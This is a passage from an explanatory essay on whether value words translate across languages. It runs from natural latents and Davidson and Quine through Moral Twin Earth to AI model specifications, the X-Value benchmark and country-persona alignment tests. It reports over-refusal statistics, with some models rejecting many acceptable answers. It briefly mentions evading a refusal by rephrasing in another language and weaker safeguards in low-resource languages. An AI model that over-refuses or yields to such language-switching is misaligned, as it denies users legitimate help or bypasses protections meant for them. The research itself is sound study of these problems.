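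Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a theorem about translation. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables, $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$. Alice's variable is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda_A) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda_A)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda_A)$$

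$$H(\Lambda_A \mid X_1) \approx 0 \quad \text{and} \quad H(\Lambda_A \mid X_2) \approx 0$$

The first condition, mediation, means that once Alice knows $\Lambda_A$, she can learn nothing more about one part from the other. The second, redundancy, means that either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda_A$, where *H* is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Temperature meets both conditions for two separate chunks of a gas. Either chunk is enough to work out the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk provide no further information about those in the other.

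If Alice's variable meets both conditions and Bob's meets the first, then Bob's variable determines Alice's, at least approximately. This is because Bob's variable accounts for everything the two parts have in common, and Alice's contains only information that both parts carry. No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee, because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his variable, so hers has to be recoverable from each of them alone.

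Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The same side usually wins both batches, so knowing the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). The theorem then implies that someone who knows only the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner.

They offer the result as a partial answer to when people from different cultures can translate each other's concepts. It covers only concepts that meet the conditions, and for many pairs of things no natural latent exists. "Disrespect" might qualify within one village, where a visitor could work out what the villagers count as disrespectful equally well from a few weddings or a few market days. But the visitor would be learning that village's standard, and the next village may have another. An English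 speaker and a Tamil speaker could learn both standards and agree about them completely, yet still use their own words for disrespect differently.

### Do capable learners find the same ones?

Wentworth regards his hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, and the theorems leave parts of it unproven. He has sometimes cited an earlier result, the Telephone Theorem, as evidence that distant parts of a system interact only through a small summary. According to the theorem, information can travel a long way only if each step approximately conserves it. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* points out that this doesn't limit how much information survives, since the theorem holds even for a system that preserves all of it.

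Another objection is that abstractions depend on the observer. *The conversation* argues that the gas's pressure, volume and temperature summarise what an observer with our senses can track, and that one with different senses might need a different summary. *Abstractions are not Natural* extends the objection to goals, using a game in which a player can change the colour of any pixel on a grid of 36 black or white pixels. One player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Another scores for white pixels around the edge and black ones in the middle. If both need a short program, the first will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "edge" and "middle". They see the same grid and have the same abilities, but their goals lead them to divide it differently.

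Wentworth replied that such differences should fade as agents become more capable. People can't see radio waves, for example, but they have found the concept useful. An agent with broad abilities needs nearly all the natural abstractions, whatever its goals, while a weaker one uses only some. He accepts that it would count against the hypothesis if capable agents with different goals didn't converge.

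He also argues, in the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, that the available abstractions are discrete. A mind may have or lack the concept of a tree, but no natural concept is only slightly different from it. On this view, values can affect which concepts a mind picks from the available set without changing the set. This would explain how a listener can learn a new word from a few examples. But his own illustration shows that discrete options can still divide the same things differently. Given a cloud of points with six clumps, one method may find six clusters, another two and another three, with no continuum between these options. Similarly, some languages have one word for green and blue, and others have two.

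Other people in that discussion raise problems that matter more for value words. One accepts that useful abstractions exist, but not the stronger claim that there is only one natural set. Another describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who track the position of a reference island, sometimes an imaginary one, against the stars. Western anthropologists thought the island was an emergency port, and the navigators had great difficulty with Western maps. Polynesians and Westerners sailed the same kind of sea, but their methods gave them different concepts of a voyage.

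The strongest of these objections is that value concepts may depend on facts about people that concepts of physical objects mostly don't. Wentworth observes that scientists can predict the speed of a sled from perhaps a dozen variables out of the billions that might have mattered. A commenter replies that this isn't true in the social sciences, and that human values look more like what those sciences study than like sleds. Someone else suggests that "tree" depends mostly on trees, while "justice" also depends on people's social instincts and the accidents of their evolution. If so, a learner without those instincts couldn't work out the concept by studying only the world apart from people.

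Language models do learn about people, though. If enough people use a concept, even an arbitrary one, it becomes useful for predicting what they will do. Learning what Tamil writers consider disrespectful, and how that differs from what English writers consider disrespectful, helps a model trained on both languages predict the next word. The better it gets at prediction, the more such differences it should learn. So even if capable learners find every useful concept, they may find two concepts where a dictionary has one entry. The close alignment between separate monolingual models supports the first two premises mainly for content that translates well, such as facts about capital cities.

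### What do value words point to?

The third premise assumes that each value word has something in the world to refer to. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth explains why this is hard to satisfy. People care about trees, friends and the happiness of strangers, which they never observe directly but infer from what they see and hear. In statistical terms, human values are a function of latent variables, the unobserved quantities in a person's model of the world.

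People also care about the things themselves rather than their own impressions of them. Someone may want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be living happily, even if they never find out. To satisfy such a wish, an AI system has to know what in the world, or in its own model of the world, corresponds to the items in that person's model. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem.

He gives an example of how a system could get it wrong. Suppose it shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place out of sight. People rank a world low only if they happen to notice mass graves, perhaps in a picture of a news broadcast. The system may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news.

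Sometimes a word can be translated even though nothing corresponds to it. A translator can translate "ghost", but if someone wants ghosts to be happy, no fact about the world would satisfy the wish. Value words can have the same problem. Suppose a community calls certain acts impure because it believes they stain the soul. An outsider who doesn't believe in souls can learn the word and translate it, but nothing in her own picture of the world matches it. She might take it to refer to the acts the community avoids, but its members would say she had missed the reason for avoiding them.

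Wentworth contrasts ghosts with trees. Examining one tree tells you something about others, so even an alien could recognise the pattern we call "tree". "Cruelty" seems to fall between the two. Cruel acts have much in common, such as pain, fear and often a wish for revenge, and noticing this would help any learner that has to predict people's behaviour. But whether a harsh, deserved punishment counts as cruel seems to depend on the people who use the concept.

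A published review of the post objects that people's models of the world can change, and suggests that each new theory should come with a map back to the categories in which a person originally stated her values. Such a map is easy to find for trees. When people saw cells in wood under a microscope, they kept the concept of a tree and learned something about trees. It is less clear what "the purity of the soul" should map to in a theory without souls. One reader of *The Plan* similarly worries that, even if natural abstractions exist, concepts such as "love" and "humor" may depend on having a human mind, and so may not come naturally to an AI system.

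Some concepts also change to suit what people value. Under American law, a landowner once owned everything above the land to an indefinite height. Aeroplanes made this inconvenient, and the law changed so that landowners could not forbid flights. In reply, Wentworth said that the legal definition had only ever been a rough proxy for a natural concept of ownership, and that lawyers had corrected the proxy. But the older concept doesn't seem to contain anything that could have settled whether aeroplanes may fly over someone's land. People seem to have settled it by weighing the landowner's interests against the traveller's, so a community that gave travel less weight could have drawn the line elsewhere without making a mistake.

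### Could a language be wholly untranslatable?

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, rejects as incoherent the opposite extreme, that people with different values live in separate conceptual worlds. A conceptual scheme is supposed to be a system of categories that gives form to experience. Davidson assumes that languages share a scheme if people can translate between them, so a completely different scheme would belong to a language we could not translate at all.

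Davidson considers two reasons we might count an untranslatable system as a language. The first is that it organises the world or experience. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, so a language that organises the world has to pick out things in the world. If it picks out events such as losing a button or stubbing a toe, it must be a good deal like our own. The second is that it fits the evidence. Davidson argues that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable.

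Davidson then argues that we have no idea of truth in another language apart from translation. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth to yield sentences such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The right-hand side translates the German into English, so we could not write it without a translation. Davidson also notes that people use familiar words to describe supposedly alien schemes. Whorf claimed that Hopi and English could not "be calibrated", but used English to convey what Hopi sentences meant.

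This is a strong argument against total failure of translation but, as Davidson himself says, it allows for smaller differences. A language may have a simple word that no word in another language matches, and we can explain the mismatch because translation succeeds almost everywhere else. He denies only that such cases add up to a different conceptual scheme. Two languages could therefore easily pass his test even if their words for honour, privacy and respect covered somewhat different cases.

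Davidson's account of how translation can partly fail raises a further difficulty. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, a similar boat with its smaller mast in a different place. He may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. If his eyesight and view are good, the second explanation is more likely. Davidson argues that we learn what people mean and what they believe at the same time, so to interpret anyone we have to assume that most of their beliefs are true. Where a disagreement remains, no evidence can force us to attribute it to different beliefs rather than different concepts.

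The same limit applies to language models. A model's answers about elections and about what counts as a democracy may make one explanation much simpler than the other, just as the speaker's good eyesight does in the yawl example, but they can't rule the other out. Looking inside the model would only partly help, because researchers usually identify an internal direction using examples that people have already labelled.

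Davidson also doesn't conclude that everyone shares a single conceptual scheme. He says that if we can't make sense of the claim that schemes differ, we can't make sense of the claim that they are one either. His argument therefore doesn't support the claim that two languages have the same concepts if they can be translated into each other.

### Can two different translations both be right?

W. V. O. Quine, whose work Davidson builds on, argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that several translations can fit all the evidence. He imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "gavagai" could also refer to attached parts of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since both are present whenever a rabbit is.

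Pointing won't settle whether "gavagai" means a rabbit or a rabbit part, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after deciding which expression means "the same". If she translates that expression as "belongs to the same animal as", the answers will also fit rabbit parts. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could both fit everything speakers say, or would say, and still conflict. In his view, no further fact makes one of them correct.

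Wentworth and Lorell start from Quine's related claim that two theories can make the same predictions with quite different internal structures. They point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so something must rule out nearly all possible meanings before a baby hears the word. This explains why everyone settles on "rabbit". Quine could accept this explanation and still deny that "rabbit" is the only correct translation.

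Choosing between "rabbit" and "rabbit parts" makes no practical difference, because a rabbit never turns up without its parts. But rival translations of a value word may agree only by luck. In an imaginary village, people use a certain word when they bow to the old, and old people hold all the offices. "Respect for age" and "respect for rank" both fit everything the villagers have said so far. When a 25-year-old magistrate arrives, the villagers should bow to him if the word means respect for rank, but not if it means respect for age. A linguist could settle this by asking the villagers what to do, whereas Quine's puzzle has no answer. But a model that has learned only from text written before the magistrate arrived may have no way to tell which translation is right.

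### Moral Twin Earth

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow for people who speak different languages, because two communities could attach their words to different natural groupings. The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment about this possibility in the early 1990s.

They adapted it from a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. On Putnam's Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. Most people judge that the word "water" there refers to a different substance. If we say that water is H₂O and someone on Twin Earth says that it isn't, we don't disagree, because we are talking about different things.

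Horgan and Timmons argued against the view that moral claims describe natural facts. As *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) explains, anyone who holds this view has to say how moral words come to refer to those facts. Perhaps "right" refers to whatever property causally regulates our practices of praise and blame. If we tend to praise acts because they maximise happiness, "right" would then refer to maximising happiness.

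Suppose people on a second planet also use "right" to praise acts and decide what to do, but a different property, such as keeping to strict duties, regulates their use of the word. On the causal theory, their word refers to something different from ours. If we call a kind lie right and they say it isn't, then by analogy with water, we don't disagree. Yet most people feel that we do, and that "right" is the correct translation of their word. Horgan and Timmons conclude that moral words don't get their reference in this way. As *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* summarizes it, causal theories are plausible for names and natural kinds such as water, but not for moral terms.

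If the common reaction is correct, people translate "right" by what speakers use it to do, not by which acts they apply it to. A perfect translation could then pair two words that apply to different acts. The instruction "do what is right" would mean the same on both planets, but people would follow it on one by telling the lie and on the other by refusing to.

Janice Dowell, in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* (2016), denies that the reaction is good evidence. In Putnam's case, the reader judges whether her own word "water" applies to a strange liquid, and as a competent speaker she has some authority on that. In the moral case, she judges whether a word in an imaginary language means the same as hers, and competence in English gives her no special insight into a language she doesn't speak. Jorn Sonderholm also tried to debunk the reaction in 2013, and Horgan and Timmons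 defended their argument against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

Some critics say that the story gives too little detail, and that the people on the two planets seem to disagree less once someone describes life on the other planet more fully. Others accept that they disagree but deny that their moral words must therefore share a meaning. Two people who want to drive to different towns are in conflict about where to go even if they agree on every fact. On one version of this reply, most moral judgements describe natural facts, but the final "ought" before an action expresses the speaker's commitment to that action.

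None of these replies would help someone who had to write one set of instructions for both planets. If Dowell is right, we don't know whether the two words have the same meaning. If the last reply is right, the plans differ and the meanings may too. Either way, the person writing the instructions would have to say what to do about kind lies.

### Thick concepts

"Good" and "right" are thin words because they evaluate an act without saying much about what it is like. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams drew attention to thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Calling a remark cruel says roughly what kind of remark it was and also condemns it. "Chaste" describes a person's sexual conduct and, traditionally, praises it.

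A translator has to match both what a value word describes and the praise or blame it expresses, but a word can lose its praise and keep its description. Many English speakers can still say who would count as chaste but no longer think of chastity as a virtue, and some use the word only as a joke. If a translator uses "chaste" for a term of serious praise in another language, readers may understand the description but miss the praise. A neutral phrase such as "sexually abstinent outside marriage" also leaves out the praise.

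Philosophers disagree about whether a translator can repair this by translating the description and adding a note that speakers approve. Those who think so treat a thick word as a plain description with an attitude attached. Williams doubted that the two can be separated so neatly, because a person needs to understand the point of the evaluation to know how speakers would apply the word to new cases. For example, defining chastity as abstinence would suggest that a married couple who send each other explicit photographs are chaste, but a community that values chastity as a form of modesty might disagree. Williams thought that an outsider could learn to predict how speakers would use the word without sharing the value. If so, a language model might do the same, provided that its training text contained enough of the speakers' reasoning and not just their verdicts.

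Even ordinary nouns don't always match across languages. Japanese has one common word for cold water, "mizu", and another for hot, "yu". But people who disagree about where "yu" begins can use a thermometer to describe the difference exactly. They have no such instrument for cruelty, and measuring a rival's distress may not settle whether mocking the rival is cruel. They may also want to draw the line in a particular place, since calling an act cruel is a way of telling people to stop.

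### Three ways value concepts can differ

Two value words can translate each other but refer to different things. Suppose people in one community have honour if they keep promises and pay their debts, while in another a family's honour depends on the sexual conduct of its daughters. Both communities praise the honourable and shame anyone who loses their honour, so each community's word is a reasonable translation of the other's. A model told to help users protect their honour might help a user from the first community repay a loan and a user from the second keep watch on his sister.

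Two communities can also agree on the clear cases of a concept but differ over its boundary. Both may think that a stranger who reads a diary invades its owner's privacy, but only one may think the same of a mother who reads her 15-year-old's messages, while the other thinks she is just looking after him. The further apart the boundaries are, the fewer cases the two communities share, and the more natural it becomes to say that their words refer to different things.

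Finally, two communities can apply a value word to exactly the same acts but give it different weight. Doctors in both may agree that hiding a terminal diagnosis from a patient is dishonest. In one community, they tell the patient because they think honesty matters more than sparing her distress. In the other, they tell only her family so that she can keep hoping.

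## How can a statement of values for an AI system work across languages?

Some value words differ between languages in what they refer to, where their boundaries lie or how much weight they carry, and a company that writes down values for an AI system has to allow for these differences. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their specifications in English.

### How published specifications treat cultural difference

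Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, describes how Anthropic moved in January 2026 from a simple list for the model to follow towards a constitution that teaches it how to think. This might help in other languages. A rule given without a reason transfers only as well as its words do, but a model that also has the reason can use it when a word fits a case badly. The model could still misread the reasons, though, in a language such as Khmer.

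Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the model should respond to most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by describing laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But it should say clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as genocide or slavery, are wrong. One example concerns the jirga, a council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. A good answer explains why communities value it and mentions that some of its rulings have drawn criticism on human rights grounds, without adding that modern courts should probably replace it.

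OpenAI also limits how far it will adapt its models to a country. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that locally relevant AI should reflect "cultural norms and values", and that localisation may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. This rule doesn't cover questions such as whether to tell a man's aunt about his illness, which concern neither tone nor fact.

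OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announces a revision that reorganises the Model Spec around five values. One of them is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new default on following social norms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what to do in difficult cases. This is a bigger problem across languages than within English, because agreement across languages is already most likely in obvious cases.

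Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that developers have little independent guidance on writing statements of values. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) mentions investment in languages that typical training data represents poorly. This investment should make models more reliable in those languages, but it doesn't settle whose boundaries they should follow. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Spec. A natural next step would be to run such tests in many languages, with native speakers judging the answers.

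### A rule with two movable boundaries

Suppose two towns that speak different languages, Alder and Birch, are considering the rule "do not share a person's private information outside their family". In Alder, a family is the parents and children of one household, and people keep their health and pay private. In Birch, a family includes aunts, cousins and in-laws, and people keep their health and marriage plans private but talk openly about pay. Both towns would endorse the rule, and it would be easy to translate with a dictionary.

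| Someone asks the assistant to pass on | Verdict in Alder | Verdict in Birch |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis, to the person's employer | Refuse | Refuse |
| A diagnosis, to the person's aunt | Refuse (an aunt isn't family) | Tell (an aunt is family) |
| A salary, to a neighbour | Refuse (pay is private) | Tell (pay isn't private) |
| A broken engagement, to a neighbour | Tell (engagements aren't private) | Refuse (engagements are private) |

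The towns agree on only one of the four cases. Birch is more permissive about the aunt and the salary but stricter about the engagement, so making the model generally more or less cautious in Birch's language would not reproduce Birch's verdicts.

### One English text, trusted to transfer

The easiest approach is to write the statement and train the model in English, then rely on the model's shared representations to carry the result into other languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues found with RefusEU that this works fairly well for plain harms, at least in European languages.

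Suppose the people who wrote the privacy rule have Alder's boundaries in mind. If the model applies these boundaries in Birch's language, it will refuse to tell the aunt about the diagnosis, which is a nuisance. It will also tell a neighbour about the broken engagement, which in Birch is a serious breach of trust. If the model instead uses the boundaries of Birch's own words, its verdicts will suit Birch, but only by luck. The people who wrote the rule can't tell from its text which will happen. They would have to test the model in Birch's language, with people from Birch judging the results.

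### Translations that native speakers check

A translator has to choose a word for "family". Suppose Birch's language has an everyday word for the wide family and another word for people who live under one roof. With the everyday word, the translated statement would follow Birch's view of who counts as family, and with the other it would follow something close to Alder's. Either way, the translator makes a policy decision, perhaps without noticing.

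Native speakers who compare the two texts sentence by sentence will probably approve the everyday word, and translating it back into English would give "family" again. They would be more likely to notice the difference if they judged the four cases using the translation while the authors judged them using the English.

No published study seems to compare a model trained on a translated specification with one trained on the original, so the case for this approach rests on indirect evidence. Translation errors can change what a model responds to, as with the Chinese phrase for emotional perceptiveness.

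Translations would also have to be kept up to date. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and the October revision makes five. Updating translations in 14 other languages each time would have taken 70 rounds of checking. The company would also need to decide which version prevails when two conflict.

### Judged examples for each language

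Developers can also keep a single text and ask native speakers of each language to judge borderline cases. They can then train the model on these judgments, test it against them, or use them to set the point at which it refuses. Aziz and colleagues considerably increased refusals of harmful requests with only a few dozen examples per language.

A new threshold would not be enough for Birch, but a few hundred example judgments about who may learn what might be. They could teach the model that in Birch, in-laws count as family and pay isn't private. This approach also measures where people draw the line, which is what matters, rather than whether two sentences match.

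The main difficulty is that the speakers of a language don't form one community. People who share a language may judge the same case differently, whether they are Arabic speakers in Egypt and Morocco, English speakers in Kenya and Britain, or a grandmother and her grandson. Developers need more than two or three judges per language to distinguish differences between languages from differences between individuals. Even with more judges, if developers train the model on the majority's verdict, they overrule everyone else, possibly including the people whose privacy is at stake.

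### A common core with room to differ

Another approach is to fix some answers for everyone and let communities differ on the rest, as the Model Spec does with slavery and euthanasia respectively. The privacy rule might forbid telling an employer about a diagnosis in every community, but leave the cases of the aunt, the salary and the engagement to local custom.

It's hard to decide what belongs in the core. Suppose a woman in Birch has fled a violent brother. He is family, so the rule as written would allow the assistant to give him her new address. Nearly everyone would want the core to prevent this, but its writers have to anticipate the case.

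OpenAI avoids part of the problem by relying on permission instead of kinship. Under the October 2025 Spec, a model should not share private data without explicit authorisation, and if nobody has said what is private, it should lean towards treating content as confidential. OpenAI places this among the rules that neither users nor localisation can override. So in either town, the aunt would learn nothing until her nephew agreed. The rule also protects the woman from her brother without anyone having to define "family". But the assistant can't always reach the person concerned, and in a town where relatives routinely share news, asking for permission each time may seem cold.

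Researchers call the broader aim pluralistic alignment. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues set out three versions of it in 2024. A model can present the range of reasonable answers to a question, answer from a particular perspective on request, or give different answers in the same proportions as a population does. OpenAI's policy on euthanasia is an example of the first.

### Can models tell consensus from legitimate disagreement?

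To follow a common core, a model has to recognise which questions belong to it. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces X-Value, a benchmark that covers this skill. It contains 4,750 question-answer pairs in 14 languages, all about public issues. The questions come from online forums such as Reddit and Zhihu. The answers come from the same forums or from language models, including models without safety restrictions.

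Two native speakers of each language first classified each issue as global or regional, and as a matter of consensus or of pluralism, where no single accepted standard settles it. They then judged the answer. On a consensus issue, an answer failed if it departed from the accepted position, excused misconduct or hid a bias by leaving things out. On a pluralism issue, it failed if it ignored local laws and sensitivities, omitted important viewpoints or pushed one side. The speakers also checked every answer for four other faults, which were false facts, inflammatory examples, insults and dangerous advice. An answer that failed any of its seven checks was unacceptable.

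Whether a firm, one-sided answer is acceptable therefore depends on how the speaker first classifies the question. If the speaker considers slavery a matter of consensus and euthanasia an open question, such an answer is acceptable for slavery but not for euthanasia.

Chen and colleagues then asked ten models, mostly released in late 2025 and early 2026, to judge the same answers. Each model did this once with a short definition of an acceptable answer and once with the full list of checks. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, and the last four columns give results for the full list.

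| Model | Definition only | Full list | Acceptable answers passed | Unacceptable answers caught | Weakest language | Strongest language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 82.6 | 78.0 | 85.1 | Vietnamese (74.0) | Arabic (89.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.2 | 81.7 | 57.8 | 94.7 | Urdu (74.6) | French (85.4) |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 69.7 | 81.5 | 87.7 | 78.0 | English (72.9) | Thai (90.6) |
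| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2 | 81.4 | 77.7 | 83.4 | Vietnamese (76.0) | Thai (86.6) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.5 | 79.9 | 75.0 | 82.5 | Korean (74.4) | French (87.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.5 | 79.8 | 55.4 | 93.1 | Urdu (70.4) | Indonesian (83.4) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.0 | 79.8 | 89.3 | 74.6 | Vietnamese (73.0) | Arabic (90.0) |
| GLM-5.1 | 74.6 | 78.9 | 83.8 | 76.2 | Indonesian (68.2) | Arabic (87.1) |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 69.4 | 78.5 | 89.7 | 72.5 | Korean (70.9) | French (85.7) |
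| GPT-5.2 | 69.8 | 74.5 | 36.9 | 94.9 | Urdu (63.6) | Chinese (79.1) |

These scores are less impressive than they look. The figures imply that a model that rejected every answer would score about 65%, because that share of the answers is unacceptable. The full list improved every model's total, but partly because it made some models reject more answers. If acceptable and unacceptable answers had equal weight as groups, GPT-5.4's score would fall from 78% with the definition to 74% with the list, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 would also do worse with the list.

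Failing a single check is enough to reject an answer, which helps explain this. If a model wrongly failed a good answer on each of the seven checks 8% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would reject 44% of good answers ($1 - 0.92^7$). GPT-5.4 rejected about 45%. Similarly, a long specification with many slightly misplaced boundaries could block a large share of harmless requests.

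Chen and colleagues found that, in the combinations of language and topic where models did worst, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were usually too strict. One of their mistakes was treating a topic as contested, and demanding a balance of views, when speakers of the language broadly agreed on it. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen were usually too lenient. They missed answers that accepted a harmful premise before correcting it.

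No model got its highest score in English. But each language has its own questions and judges, so the Urdu scores might be low because the questions were harder or because the judges applied the checks differently.

X-Value also leaves out some of the cases that would reveal most about boundaries. Chen and colleagues discarded an item if a third native speaker could not reconcile the two original judgements. They also had five language models review the answers that people had accepted, and sent an answer back for a second review if at least four models objected. The models did not review rejected answers, so this step would tend to increase the number of rejections. Two of the five reviewing models were also among the ten models tested.

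Any scheme of this kind can also treat a question as settled while a minority still disputes it. Chen and colleagues point out that people in the United States may treat an LGBT issue as one of individual rights, while many in Arab countries see it as a violation of traditional morality. If native speakers declared such an issue a matter of regional consensus, an answer that defended the local minority could fail for departing from the accepted position.

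### Does naming a country help?

If a specification leaves room for local norms, the model has to know what they are and apply them when someone names the place. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 questions from the World Values Survey. The researchers put each question to four models in the languages of 13 countries, including Egypt, India, Kenya and Mexico, and framed it in four ways. They named no country, said that the user came from the country, told the model to answer as a person from there, or asked the model to predict what such a person would say.

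For each answer *R*, they measured how much closer it was to the responses *H* of the country's people than the model's plain English answer *B* had been:

$$\text{alignment} = d(B, H) - d(R, H)$$

The distance *d* runs from 0 to 1. If 70% of a country's respondents say yes to a yes-or-no question, a model that switches its answer from no to yes cuts its distance from 0.7 to 0.3, so its alignment is 0.4. The table gives the average alignments, which are negative where the model's answers moved away from those of the country's people.

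| Model | Local language only | User is from the country | Model plays a person from there | Model predicts such a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Using the local language barely brought the answers closer to those of local people. Other evidence that models adopt the values of a language's speakers is also weak. Saying where the user came from helped three models slightly. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, whose results hardly differed between the three framings that named a country. In all 13 countries, GPT-5.4 and Gemini did better when predicting than when playing a role.

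GPT-5.4 and Gemini evidently contain more information about what people in a country think than they use when someone only mentions the country. A developer who wanted local norms to count could have the model first predict what local people would say and then decide how much weight to give that prediction. This would also keep the prediction visible, so someone could check it.

Even the best results were modest. Prediction reduced GPT-5.4's distance from the survey answers by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Its answers moved by 0.261 on average, so much of the movement was in the wrong direction or went too far. The gains were largest on religion, gender roles and work, and smallest on trust in institutions and on democracy. Wedgwood and colleagues also cite earlier findings that prompts about nationality can produce stereotyped reasoning. Models may do well on topics for which a country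 has a reputation.

The measure can't detect that problem. In the example with 70% saying yes, no single answer can get closer than 0.3, because it can't represent the 30% who say no. A model that always gave the majority's answer would get the best possible score while misrepresenting millions of people. The 21,008 responses also work out to only one for each combination of model, framing, question and country, so wording or chance could easily skew an individual result.

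### Should a model answer alike in every language?

OpenAI requires its models to apply the same standards to similar situations. Its example is two identical proofs of Pythagoras's theorem, one by Mike and one by Maria, which should get the same mark. It seems just as unfair to give a woman one judgement when she asks a question in Hindi and another when she asks the same question in English. If standards differ between languages, someone who gets a refusal in English might also get around it by asking again in Swahili. And a person's language is a poor guide to their values. An Arabic speaker may have left her country because she rejected its customs, and an assistant that assumed she shared them would serve her poorly.

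When a model's answers vary by language, the differences don't always reflect the views of the people who speak those languages. Waight and colleagues' evidence suggests that commercial models describe the Chinese government more favorably in Chinese partly because of scripted state news. Respecting that difference as a cultural perspective would mean treating the government's media strategy as if it were its citizens' opinion.

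Critics of a uniform answer reply that it still has to draw its boundary somewhere. Applying Alder's idea of family everywhere isn't neutral, because it imposes that idea on Birch through a tool that people there may use every day and gradually adapt to. In the Spec, OpenAI says that its assistant should help humanity, not shape it, and in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) it says that it wants more people to help shape AI. A single English definition of privacy fits badly with both aims.

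The two sides are partly talking about different things. The case for uniformity is strongest when one person asks the same question in two languages, and the case for variation when people in different circumstances ask similar questions. A nurse from Birch should get the same advice about her nephew's diagnosis whether she writes in English or in her own language, but a nurse from Alder might reasonably get different advice. The model should therefore respond to what it knows about the user's situation and treat her language as weak evidence about it. Wedgwood and colleagues also question whether speaking a language implies anything about a person's values.

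The one exception is the user's own wording, which is part of what she asks for. If she tells the assistant in Birch's language to keep something "in the family", and her word for family includes cousins, the cousins may know. An assistant that silently replaced her word with the English one would disobey her.

On this view, it is a defect when a model is less protected against dangerous requests in low-resource languages, describes a government more favorably when asked in some languages than in others, or changes its verdict because a translated phrase is slightly milder than the original. Nobody chose these differences, and no community has asked for them.

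Other differences are useful. OpenAI wants its models to give suicide crisis lines that suit the user's location, and legal advice needs to fit the user's country. A model can also follow local habits in how it addresses people, which examples it uses and the order in which it raises considerations, without depriving anyone of information or protection.

The hardest cases are customs that benefit some members of a community at the expense of others. A mother who reads her 15-year-old's messages may be doing what her neighbours expect, but the child may disagree with them. A patient whose doctors would tell her family about her illness before telling her might welcome the custom or dread it. An assistant can often ask her. When it can't, it needs a default, and the people who write its specification could at least state whose custom they based the default on and let people from that community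 and others challenge it.
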